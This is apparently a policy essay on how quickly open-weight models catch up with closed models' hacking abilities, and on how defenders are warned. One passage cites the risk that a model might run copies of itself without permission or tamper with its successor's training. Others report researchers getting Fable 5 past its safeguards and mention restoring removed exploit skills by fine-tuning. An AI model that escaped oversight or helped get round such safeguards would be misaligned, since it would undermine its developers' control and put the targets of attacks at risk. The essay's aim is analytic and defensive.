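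The Decoder attributed Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits to the filters on the Claude outputs it may have learned from. One argument for this explanation is that CAISI and AISI tested the American models with those filters switched off, so the models' high scores reflect skills that a customer, or a company collecting outputs, could hardly access. If the filters were the main cause, a closed developer could lengthen the lag for one dangerous skill while its models' other skills spread as usual.

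K3's results don't fit the explanation that filtering was the cause, which would have left it weak where Anthropic filters and strong elsewhere. The Decoder later reported that K3 also trailed far behind the frontier in mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to filter. Irregular found that K3 could solve several separate tasks in browser exploitation and memory corruption, often by adapting exploit techniques already public. So K3 had learned a fair amount of what the filters block, probably from ordinary published sources.

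The weakness should also have lasted until Moonshot found another teacher model, but about three months later K3.1 Pro was solving 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks. It did so even though the company had removed security data from the model's training.

An ordinary lag explains K3's weakness about as well as filtering does. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged the model to be at least four months behind the closed frontier overall, and most likely six. Closed models released four to six months before K3, between January and March, predate the April jump in exploit development and would also have looked weak beside Mythos Preview. Filtering may have contributed, but relying on it for more than a few months of delay would be unwise.

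### The November chip rule

The US restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so Chinese developers have been renting them in other countries. In July the US government said that Moonshot had bought Nvidia's Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions, according to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026).

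The rule regulates chips, not rental contracts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a Chinese-headquartered company. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is small for a company training a leading model. Linked data centres count as one. A data centre already providing this much has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

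People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that if the company loses all its overseas computing power, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer. Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The rule could also delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Doubling the interval between releases does not double the lag. Suppose that only one open developer matters, that it publishes a model every *R* months, and that each model matches the closed models of *L* months earlier. A new closed capability becomes openly available with the first open release that comes at least *L* months later. The wait is therefore between *L* and *L* + *R* months, with an average of *L* + *R*/2. If *L* is three months:

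| Interval between open releases | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 15 months |

The real effect could be smaller, because several developers publish at different times and the big hacking gains of 2026 came in updates to existing models. It could also be larger, because a developer with fewer chips may produce weaker models, which increases *L*. More efficient training would make up for some of the lost chips. If Moonshot's claim of a 2.5-fold efficiency gain is right, that gain alone could offset losing 60% of its chips. Distillation also saves computing power, so developers who can no longer distill need more chips just as chips get harder to rent.

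None of this will lengthen the lag straight away, because developers can still publish models they have already trained, existing services can continue until February, and the government may grant some licences.

### What developers choose to release

Before publishing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of its training and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained on the unfiltered data. In each test task, the model receives the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and must run its own code on the target within three attempts. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

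The removal more than halved the odds of success, but its effect was small compared with the progress since K3. It cancelled about a sixth of the gain measured in percentage points, or a little over a quarter on a scale like CAISI's, where each step multiplies the odds by the same factor. If the skill had grown evenly on either scale over the 100 days between the two models, the removal would have set it back by two to four weeks. Maier points out that outsiders can't check these figures because the test is internal.

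The effect on what attackers could download was even smaller, because another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot's own figures. One developer's caution does little to lengthen the lag when a less cautious developer releases an equally good model.

Somebody might also restore the missing skill by fine-tuning the model on security tasks. Moonshot's figures don't show how much training that would take. K3.1 Pro already solves four tasks in five, so there isn't much to restore, and Z.AI achieved a much larger gain through post-training alone. Few criminals could retrain a model with nearly three trillion parameters, but a state or a well-funded company could, and a single upload would make the result available to others.

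Moonshot says it doesn't want its open weights to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and it thinks capability should spread gradually. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer made this a rule, defenders could count on a lag of at least three months, though only behind closed models that the public can use.

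Developers could also stop publishing weights. There are small signs of more caution. Z.AI, for example, planned two weeks of safety testing before releasing GLM-5.3's weights. In October, China proposed banning exports of technology that generates malware with AI and limiting exports of automated tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). It is unclear whether these rules would cover the weights of a general model that happens to be good at hacking.

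If only one company stopped releasing open-weight models, the lag might hardly change. In August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied on Artificial Analysis's general index, so either could have replaced the other. If all the Chinese developers stopped, the best remaining open-weight model would be Amazon's Ergo. That would raise the lag in general ability from 93 days to 177, by Raschka's December figures.

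Closed developers also affect the lag through their decisions about which models to offer customers. If a company withholds its best model, rivals can't collect that model's outputs and have to train on those of a weaker one. By the DeepSeek estimate, losing distillation altogether could add three to six months to the lag. But outsiders would also lose the public release as evidence that the capability exists and as the starting date for the forecast. Suppose that a public release in March would have led to an open match in August, and that withholding the model delays the match until November. Defenders would have had five months to prepare after the release, but if the model is withheld and they get no other notice, they have no time to prepare, even though the match comes later.

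When a developer limits access to a closed model, rivals have fewer chances to copy it, which avoids much of the loss of warning time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected companies, so defenders were still warned.

### The same lag at a faster pace

A lag that stays the same in months can hide a growing difference in ability. If the length of task that the best closed models can complete doubles at a steady rate, and open models trail by a fixed lag, then

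open task length ÷ closed task length = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time).

Take a lag of four months and a closed model that can complete eight-hour tasks:

| Closed models' task length doubles every | Open models can complete tasks of |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 5.7 hours |
| 4 months | 4 hours |
| 2 months | 2 hours |

Something like this may have happened in hacking. For most of 2025, AISI put the lag at six to ten months and estimated that task length was doubling every eight months. At an eight-month lag, open models were one doubling behind and could handle tasks half as long as closed models could. By mid-2026 the lag was four to seven months, but AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. At a lag of five and a half months, open models were about 1.2 doublings behind and could handle tasks only about 44% as long. The lag had fallen by two and a half months, but the difference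 in ability had stayed about the same or grown slightly. Mowshowitz similarly wrote that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models, but that each month now brought more progress.

The measured lag also becomes misleading if only the closed developers speed up. Suppose open models are 8 points behind on some index and both groups gain 2 points a month, which gives a lag of four months. The closed developers then double their pace to 4 points a month. After half a year, they are 20 points ahead. The open models are level with the closed models of five months earlier, so the measured lag has grown by only one month. But at 2 points a month, the open developers need another ten months to match the current closed models.

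Open developers also sped up in 2026, which is why AISI's estimate of the lag predicted the arrival of K3.1 Pro so well. If the chip rule and the blocks on distillation work, open developers may not be able to speed up again.

### When to widen the range and when to drop the old lag

As long as the same developers keep publishing, a forecaster can keep the old lag and widen the range around it. For a hacking capability that first appears in a closed model in early 2027, AISI's four to seven months might become four to twelve. The lower end should stay at four months because strong base models are already public and post-training can improve them within weeks. The upper end has to allow for the three to six months in the DeepSeek estimate or the three months that a doubled release interval would add on average. Adding both in full would probably be too much, since neither distillation nor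 overseas computing has been cut off completely.

If the leading open developers stop publishing their weights, the old lag no longer applies, and the forecast should use the lag of the best open developer that still publishes them. If an open developer reaches a capability first, or closed developers stop revealing what their models can do, the forecast has no starting date, so the old lag can't be used.

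If the gap in points keeps growing over several open releases, it is better to stop forecasting from the past lag and instead extend the open models' own trend to estimate when they will reach the closed model's level. GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next major model should provide the first good evidence of whether this has become necessary.

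## Models that developers keep internal

Most of the lags so far count from the day a developer released a closed model, and those for Mythos Preview count from the day Anthropic announced it. But developers have their models before then. Delaney and Acharya (2025) wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company for testing and refinement. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model that was better at mathematics. That model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI was not going to release it for months.

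Keeping models internal before release doesn't make the forecast less accurate as long as the hidden lead, the time between a closed developer first having a capability and releasing it, stays the same. Suppose the hidden lead is always two months, and open-weight developers match a capability eight months after a closed developer first has it. The lag measured from release is then six months, so a forecaster can add six months to the release date and get the right answer without knowing about the hidden lead.

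Forecasts based on release dates become inaccurate when developers change how long they keep models internal. If closed developers hold models back for five months, the open match comes three months after the release, and a forecast that still adds six months to the release date is three months late. If they hold models back for nine months, the open match comes a month before the closed release. Defenders would see the lag disappear even though open developers had not sped up. The real error would probably be smaller, because withholding a model also makes it harder for open developers to distill.

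### How long the hidden lead is

Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates for internal release and announcement. According to the system card published with the model, Anthropic made a first early version available to its staff on 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours checking that it would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never run such a check on a model before. It announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after the internal release.

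Six weeks is a minimum, since Anthropic had already seen signs during training that the model would be very capable, but the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced. The general public got a model of this class on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff did, when Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as hacking and biology. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

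OpenAI's o3 took about as long. Epoch AI's table of models dates its publication to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, 117 days later. After malicious training, the open-weight gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's biology questions. It came out 3.6 months after o3's release but 7.5 months after OpenAI first presented o3. The second figure is less certain because the version OpenAI released may have differed from the one it presented.

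*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. AISI's lag of four to seven months is counted from public releases. If Amodei was counting from internal models, the difference suggests a hidden lead of about two to five months, which fits the dates above. This is only a rough check, because he did not say what he was counting from and was not writing about hacking in particular.

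Internal models' lead over public ones may have grown since. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. The sources are anonymous and gave no dates or scores, so their account can't be used to estimate the lead in months.

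The part about mathematics is easy to confirm, however. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. These results leave little doubt that the internal models are much better at mathematics than released ones. They are weaker evidence about hacking, although Mills's sources say progress there has also been rapid.

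### Released soon, announced but withheld, or kept silent

Defenders' time to prepare starts when they learn what a closed model can do and ends when an open-weight model can do the same. When a developer keeps a model internal, a long lead over open-weight models gives defenders more time only if someone tells them about the model.

In the simplest case, the developer releases the model soon. OpenAI did this with Astra, after giving some notice. By 14 August 2026 it had said that it was slowing the release because it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes this decision as a reversal of roles with Anthropic. On 1 September OpenAI said the model had reached its "critical" threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it planned a broad release soon, with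 the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. Defenders therefore heard about the danger at least 18 days before the public could use the model. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, defenders have a little over four and a half to seven and a half months to prepare.

Mythos Preview is an example of the second case, in which the developer announces a model but withholds it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 253 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview and 211 days after the announcement. Defenders who relied on the announcement therefore missed the first six weeks, about a sixth of the time they could have had. Some people knew earlier because Anthropic had given the model to outside testers, including government organisations.

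In the third case the developer says nothing. The same dates show how much silence would have cost in 2026.

| What the developers do | First public sign | Days until the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tells defenders when internal use begins | 24 February | 253 |
| Anthropic announces and withholds the model (what happened) | 7 April | 211 |
| Anthropic releases it to everyone | 7 April | 211 or fewer |
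| Anthropic stays silent, OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 195 |
| Both stay silent | 27 July, from Kimi K3 | 100 |

The third row says "or fewer" because rivals could have trained on the model's outputs.

If only Anthropic had stayed silent, the warning would have come just 16 days later, because OpenAI had a similar model almost ready. That warning would have been weaker, though, because GPT-5.5 made a smaller jump in exploit development. If both companies had stayed silent, the first sign would have been Kimi K3's single complete run through "The Last Ones" in July. That would have left 100 days to prepare for a more reliable open model and no time to prepare for K3.

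Amodei also wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that's right, one secretive developer is a fairly small problem for forecasters, because a competitor will soon release a similar model. Forecasters would have a serious problem if all the leading companies held back their models at once.

Anthropic's "Model 2" falls between the second case and the third. The company disclosed it in a risk report on 14 August, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos 5. Staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, but Anthropic had no plans to release it and told Axios that it trains many exploratory models like it. The improvement was noticeable but smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic was also less confident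 in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements. Outsiders learned that a stronger model existed but not what defenders should prepare for, so the notice delay had not ended.

### When public models stop tracking the frontier

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently.

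Suppose every leading closed developer stopped releasing models in January, while internal models and open-weight models both kept improving by two points a month on some index.

| | January | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best internal model | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 |
| Best public closed model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best open-weight model | 92 | 96 | 100 | 104 |
| Open model's distance from the best public model | 8 behind | 4 behind | level | 4 ahead |
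| Open model's distance from the best internal model | 12 behind | 12 behind | 12 behind | 12 behind |

Open developers would still be six months behind in July, as they were in January. But evaluators who can test only public models would report that open developers had caught up in May and taken the lead by July. Someone could easily conclude from these reports that export controls had failed or that closed companies had run out of ideas. Defenders would also lose the early warning they get from public closed models, because from May onwards the public would not have seen any new capability before it appeared in an open-weight model.

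Announcing a model without giving access to it doesn't provide the index with a score. Epoch's table lists AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system from May 2026 that it marks as unreleased, but shows no score for it.

In hacking, evaluators already depend on the companies' cooperation, since Anthropic offers the general public only Fable 5, with its safeguards on.

Despite Anthropic's pause, the public series remains useful as long as another closed developer near the frontier keeps releasing roughly its best model. Because Anthropic announced the pause, forecasters at least know not to treat its newest public model as its best.

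### If someone steals the weights

An open-weight developer normally has to build a model before publishing it, but if someone steals a closed model's weights and posts them online, the lag between closed and open-weight models disappears. If someone had copied Mythos Preview in early March and published it at once, anyone could have downloaded it about a month before Anthropic announced it.

Delaney and Acharya explain that internal models make especially good targets for theft because a rival that steals a model after its release gets something the developer has had for months. To catch up with the frontier, the rival has to steal the next model while it is still internal.

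The forecast estimates when a capability will be available to everyone, but the first dangerous user may have it earlier. A government that stole a model would probably not publish it, so evaluators would measure the same lag between closed and open models as before, and the forecast might still prove accurate. By then, one of the most capable attackers would have had the model for months without safeguards.

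It is hard to say how likely such a theft is. In 2024, the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for AI developers, from SL1, which should stop hobby hackers, to SL5, which should stop the world's most elite attackers. Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as aligned with SL2. Delaney and Acharya think that SL5 would be too expensive for any single company, and that the strictest measures, such as fully isolated networks, could slow development and put off talented staff.

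They also list some real breaches. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. By their account, neither breach involved copied weights.

Anthropic seems to take the risk seriously. It delayed the initial large-scale training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend it if progress by January is not good enough. His account implies that Anthropic's security in November fell short of what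 it wanted for the next model.

### Whether a model is safer inside the company

A company has good reasons to keep a model internal for a while. It can test the model and fix faults, criminals can't use the model through the public service, and competitors can't train on its outputs. Delaney and Acharya suggest that security firms could use the new model during this time to find and repair flaws. Mills describes the idea that companies could keep frontier models internal and offer outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics.

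"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The 2026 hack of Hugging Face supports this, since unreleased models were behind it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise long before release. For example, a model that doesn't share its developer's aims might start running copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor.

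Internal use can also lengthen the hidden lead. A company whose best model writes code and generates training data can build the next one faster, and the more useful the model is for research, the less reason the company has to sell it to competitors. Delaney and Acharya predicted this in 2025, and Anthropic's heavy use of Model 2 is consistent with that.

### What the law requires developers to report

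Developers already have some duties to report on internal models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three require developers of frontier models to plan how they will manage the risks of internal use, and to write reports describing their safeguards and the remaining risks.

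Under SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The state's public records law does not give outsiders a right to see them. Developers must publish a general safety framework, but they only have to publish a report on a new model when they make it available to others, so a model that never leaves the company may never appear in a public document.

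The European code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models by the time they put the model on the European market, and they update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Because the deadline depends on when a model reaches the market, the code seems poorly suited to giving early notice of models that developers keep internal.

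These rules deal mainly with harm from the company's own use of a model, such as the model escaping its control. A company could comply by showing that it guards the model well, without revealing how good the model is at writing exploits. A quarterly summary can also arrive too late to give early warning. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it, so California's officials could have received the summary after the public announcement.

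Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a company write a new risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This would give much better early warning than a fixed schedule, because the report would arrive near the start of the hidden lead. They would share some details, such as signs of threats from the company's own employees, only with regulators.

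Anthropic's voluntary policy had a similar gap in the spring. It required the company to publish an analysis when it released a significantly more capable model, but staff had been using Mythos Preview since February. When Anthropic announced the model in April, its latest risk report covered no model more capable than Opus 4.6. The August report improved on this by disclosing Model 2.

### Outside testers with inside access

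According to Apollo Research, until recently outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. They could check the developer's claims but had little chance to warn anyone early. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with roughly the same access as an employee, and can follow a model during training.

Anthropic said on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Other developers may follow, since those that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants embedded evaluators to be one of five elements of a future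 law on frontier AI.

METR published its first results from this access on 5 November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research and development. The public would probably never have heard of this disagreement if no outside evaluator had seen the private version of the report. But METR published it 113 days after 15 July, nearly the whole of a four-month lag.

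Confidentiality is the other limitation. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk and say whether redactions affected its findings. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

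A forecaster needs far less information than METR had to leave out. An evaluator would only need to publish that a model in internal use since a certain date completes a certain cyber range in, say, eight of ten attempts. Companies may not like their rivals learning that this can be done and roughly how far behind they are, but the rivals would learn very little about how to do it. OpenAI disclosed a similar amount when it said in August that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities. An evaluator could add a score and a date, including for models that the company never intends to release.

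## How findings reach the people who must defend

A published score helps defenders only if it reaches them in time and in a form they can use. In 2026, news about AI hacking capabilities reached different defenders months apart, so they had different amounts of time to prepare. Some received the model itself, while others received only a warning.

| Who | What they got | From | Days until the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
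|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | Mythos Preview | 24 February | 253 |
| First outside partners | Mythos Preview | some weeks before 7 April | more than 211 |
| The public | the announcement and test results | 7 April | 211 |
| Defenders vetted by OpenAI | GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals | 23 April | 195 |
| About 150 more partners of Anthropic | Mythos Preview | 2 June at the earliest | 155 |
| Readers of the Five Eyes warning | general advice | 22 June | 135 |
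| Applicants to Anthropic's wider programme | Mythos 5.1 | 6 October | 29 |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme it announced with the model on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

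Partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Once Anthropic's free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. They agreed to share with one another what they learned, as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Everyone else could read the system card and technical descriptions of some flaws that software makers had already repaired. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the full description. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches the hash, which proves that Anthropic knew about the flaw in April. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, so publishing it doesn't help attackers, but it also doesn't help the people running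 the faulty software, who must wait for a repair.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing the first 200 by how many people an attack could affect is sensible, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But a local hospital or water company would rarely qualify, and has to wait for repairs from its suppliers. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

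Organisations that were left out spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In October Anthropic replaced invitations with applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, and Glasswing's members are moving to the highest.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
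| Permitted work | analysing malware, checking flaws, responding to attacks | authorised attacks on ordinary systems, writing exploits | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | organisations and individuals | organisations | organisations |
| Maximum users | no default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | two days | two weeks, currently longer | none |

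Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. Members of every tier must let Anthropic keep data on their use, with some exceptions. They must also meet security conditions that get stricter with each tier. Even for Defense Access, an organisation must use multi-factor authentication and replace its access keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks.

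These conditions make it harder for a criminal to get in through a careless member. They probably also keep out some of the organisations that most need help, since a small utility with no security staff may be unable to meet them. Cost is now less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices from $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

### OpenAI's trusted access

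OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 to the public in April but restricted what most customers could do with it. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, people who prove their identity and defensive purpose get fewer refusals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, far more than Anthropic let into Glasswing.

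OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an attack that exploits the flaw. With trusted access, the model writes the attack so that a defender can check that a repair works, but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI opened on 7 May to a small group protecting critical infrastructure, will also run it against a live website. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable.

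OpenAI's approach gives wider notice than Glasswing did, because any customer can test the model's permitted abilities and see roughly how good it is. But attackers can also try to get around the filters, and rivals can collect the outputs for distillation.

Filters also hinder defenders who haven't signed up in advance. Axios reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate its 2026 breach after safeguards prevented it from using American frontier models for the work. A programme that takes two days to admit a company is little help if that company is already under attack.

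### The June shutdown

In June 2026 the US government in effect took Anthropic's strongest models offline, though some defenders kept an older version. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

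*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept access to Mythos Preview after the order, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

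American defenders in the approved group lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and others lost it for longer. Two weeks is a small part of the 148 days between the release of Mythos 5 and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The bigger problem is that defenders, especially those outside the United States, learned that they could lose a tool overnight without explanation.

The reason was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but if its report is right, the government took Fable 5 away from defenders over a capability that attackers could already get from other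 models.

### What governments learn and what they pass on

Government testers often see closed models before the public does. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government, AISI and several private organisations helped test its safeguards. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security.

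AISI probably gives defenders their most useful public notice, because it publishes what a model did, on which test and in how many attempts. CAISI has also published detailed evaluations, though its best-known reports in 2026 were about Chinese models.

Other parts of the US government are building a more secretive channel. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, requires agencies to set up a classified process for testing AI models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

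Some hidden leads are much longer than 30 days. If a company uses a model internally for four months before giving it to partners, and the government gets it for the last 30 days, officials learn about the capability three months late. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, which helps with checking the final product but is bad for early warning. This delay is therefore likely to continue.

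Axios' sources also said that the framework leaves out open models and does not restrict them once they are released. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source said that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that."

This gap is less serious for early warning because dangerous capabilities have mostly appeared first in closed models, which the framework covers. But the framework would miss a capability that appeared first in an open model, and it doesn't require anyone to say when open models catch up.

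A more serious weakness is that the government may collect information without sharing it with defenders. The White House did not plan to publish the framework. The threshold is secret too, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order asks the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But it doesn't require officials to tell those organisations that a new model has crossed the threshold.

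On 22 June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, publicly warned about AI's coming effect on hacking. Their statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), says, "The timeline is not years, it is months." It advises organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported equipment, tighten access to critical systems and rehearse their response to an attack.

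The Five Eyes agencies issued this warning 76 days after Anthropic's announcement and ten days into the shutdown of Mythos 5. They meant it for leaders in every industry, many of whom would never have read a system card, and a director could use it to justify a bigger security budget. But the agencies named no model, cited no test result and gave no expected date for open-weight models. They also said their advice was not new, so an organisation already following it would have learned little from the warning.

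### Industry channels and a proposal from 2024

In 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. This can help one developer learn from another's discovery before releasing a similar model. But the agreement mostly helps companies that already have the best information, because hospitals, software maintainers and the leading Chinese open-weight developers are not parties to it.

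In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw traditionally tells the software's maker privately, then publishes the details after the maker has had time to fix it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts this practice to AI capabilities that can be used for both good and harm.

1. A finder, such as a developer, government tester or independent researcher, discovers evidence of a dangerous capability.
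2. The finder reports it to a central coordinator, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.
3. The coordinator assesses the reports and picks out the important ones.
4. It passes these to defenders, including government agencies and companies that can do something about the danger.
5. The defenders investigate further and prepare a response.

Warning defenders about a model capability is only partly like disclosing a software flaw. The software's owner can repair the flaw, and publishing the details then does much less harm. But no repair removes a capability from every future open-weight model, so the coordinator has to reach many different defenders and can't promise that the danger will be gone by a fixed date.

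Parts of the proposal now exist. CAISI, AISI and embedded evaluators act as finders, and California and the EU have created some reporting duties. The executive order gave agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse that checks software flaws and coordinates their repair, and Anthropic has promised to take part. The clearinghouse comes close to the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues wanted, but it handles software flaws, not model capabilities.

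The fourth step is the weakest. The clearinghouse might tell a utility about a hundred flaws but not that open-weight models will probably be able to exploit such flaws within six months. The order's testing process also covers only hacking, so it doesn't help a developer that finds a dangerous biological capability and wants to warn vaccine makers or DNA companies.

### Two weeks' notice from Z.AI

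When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two weeks before it planned to publish the weights, it let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. The same day, it opened a website where it said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

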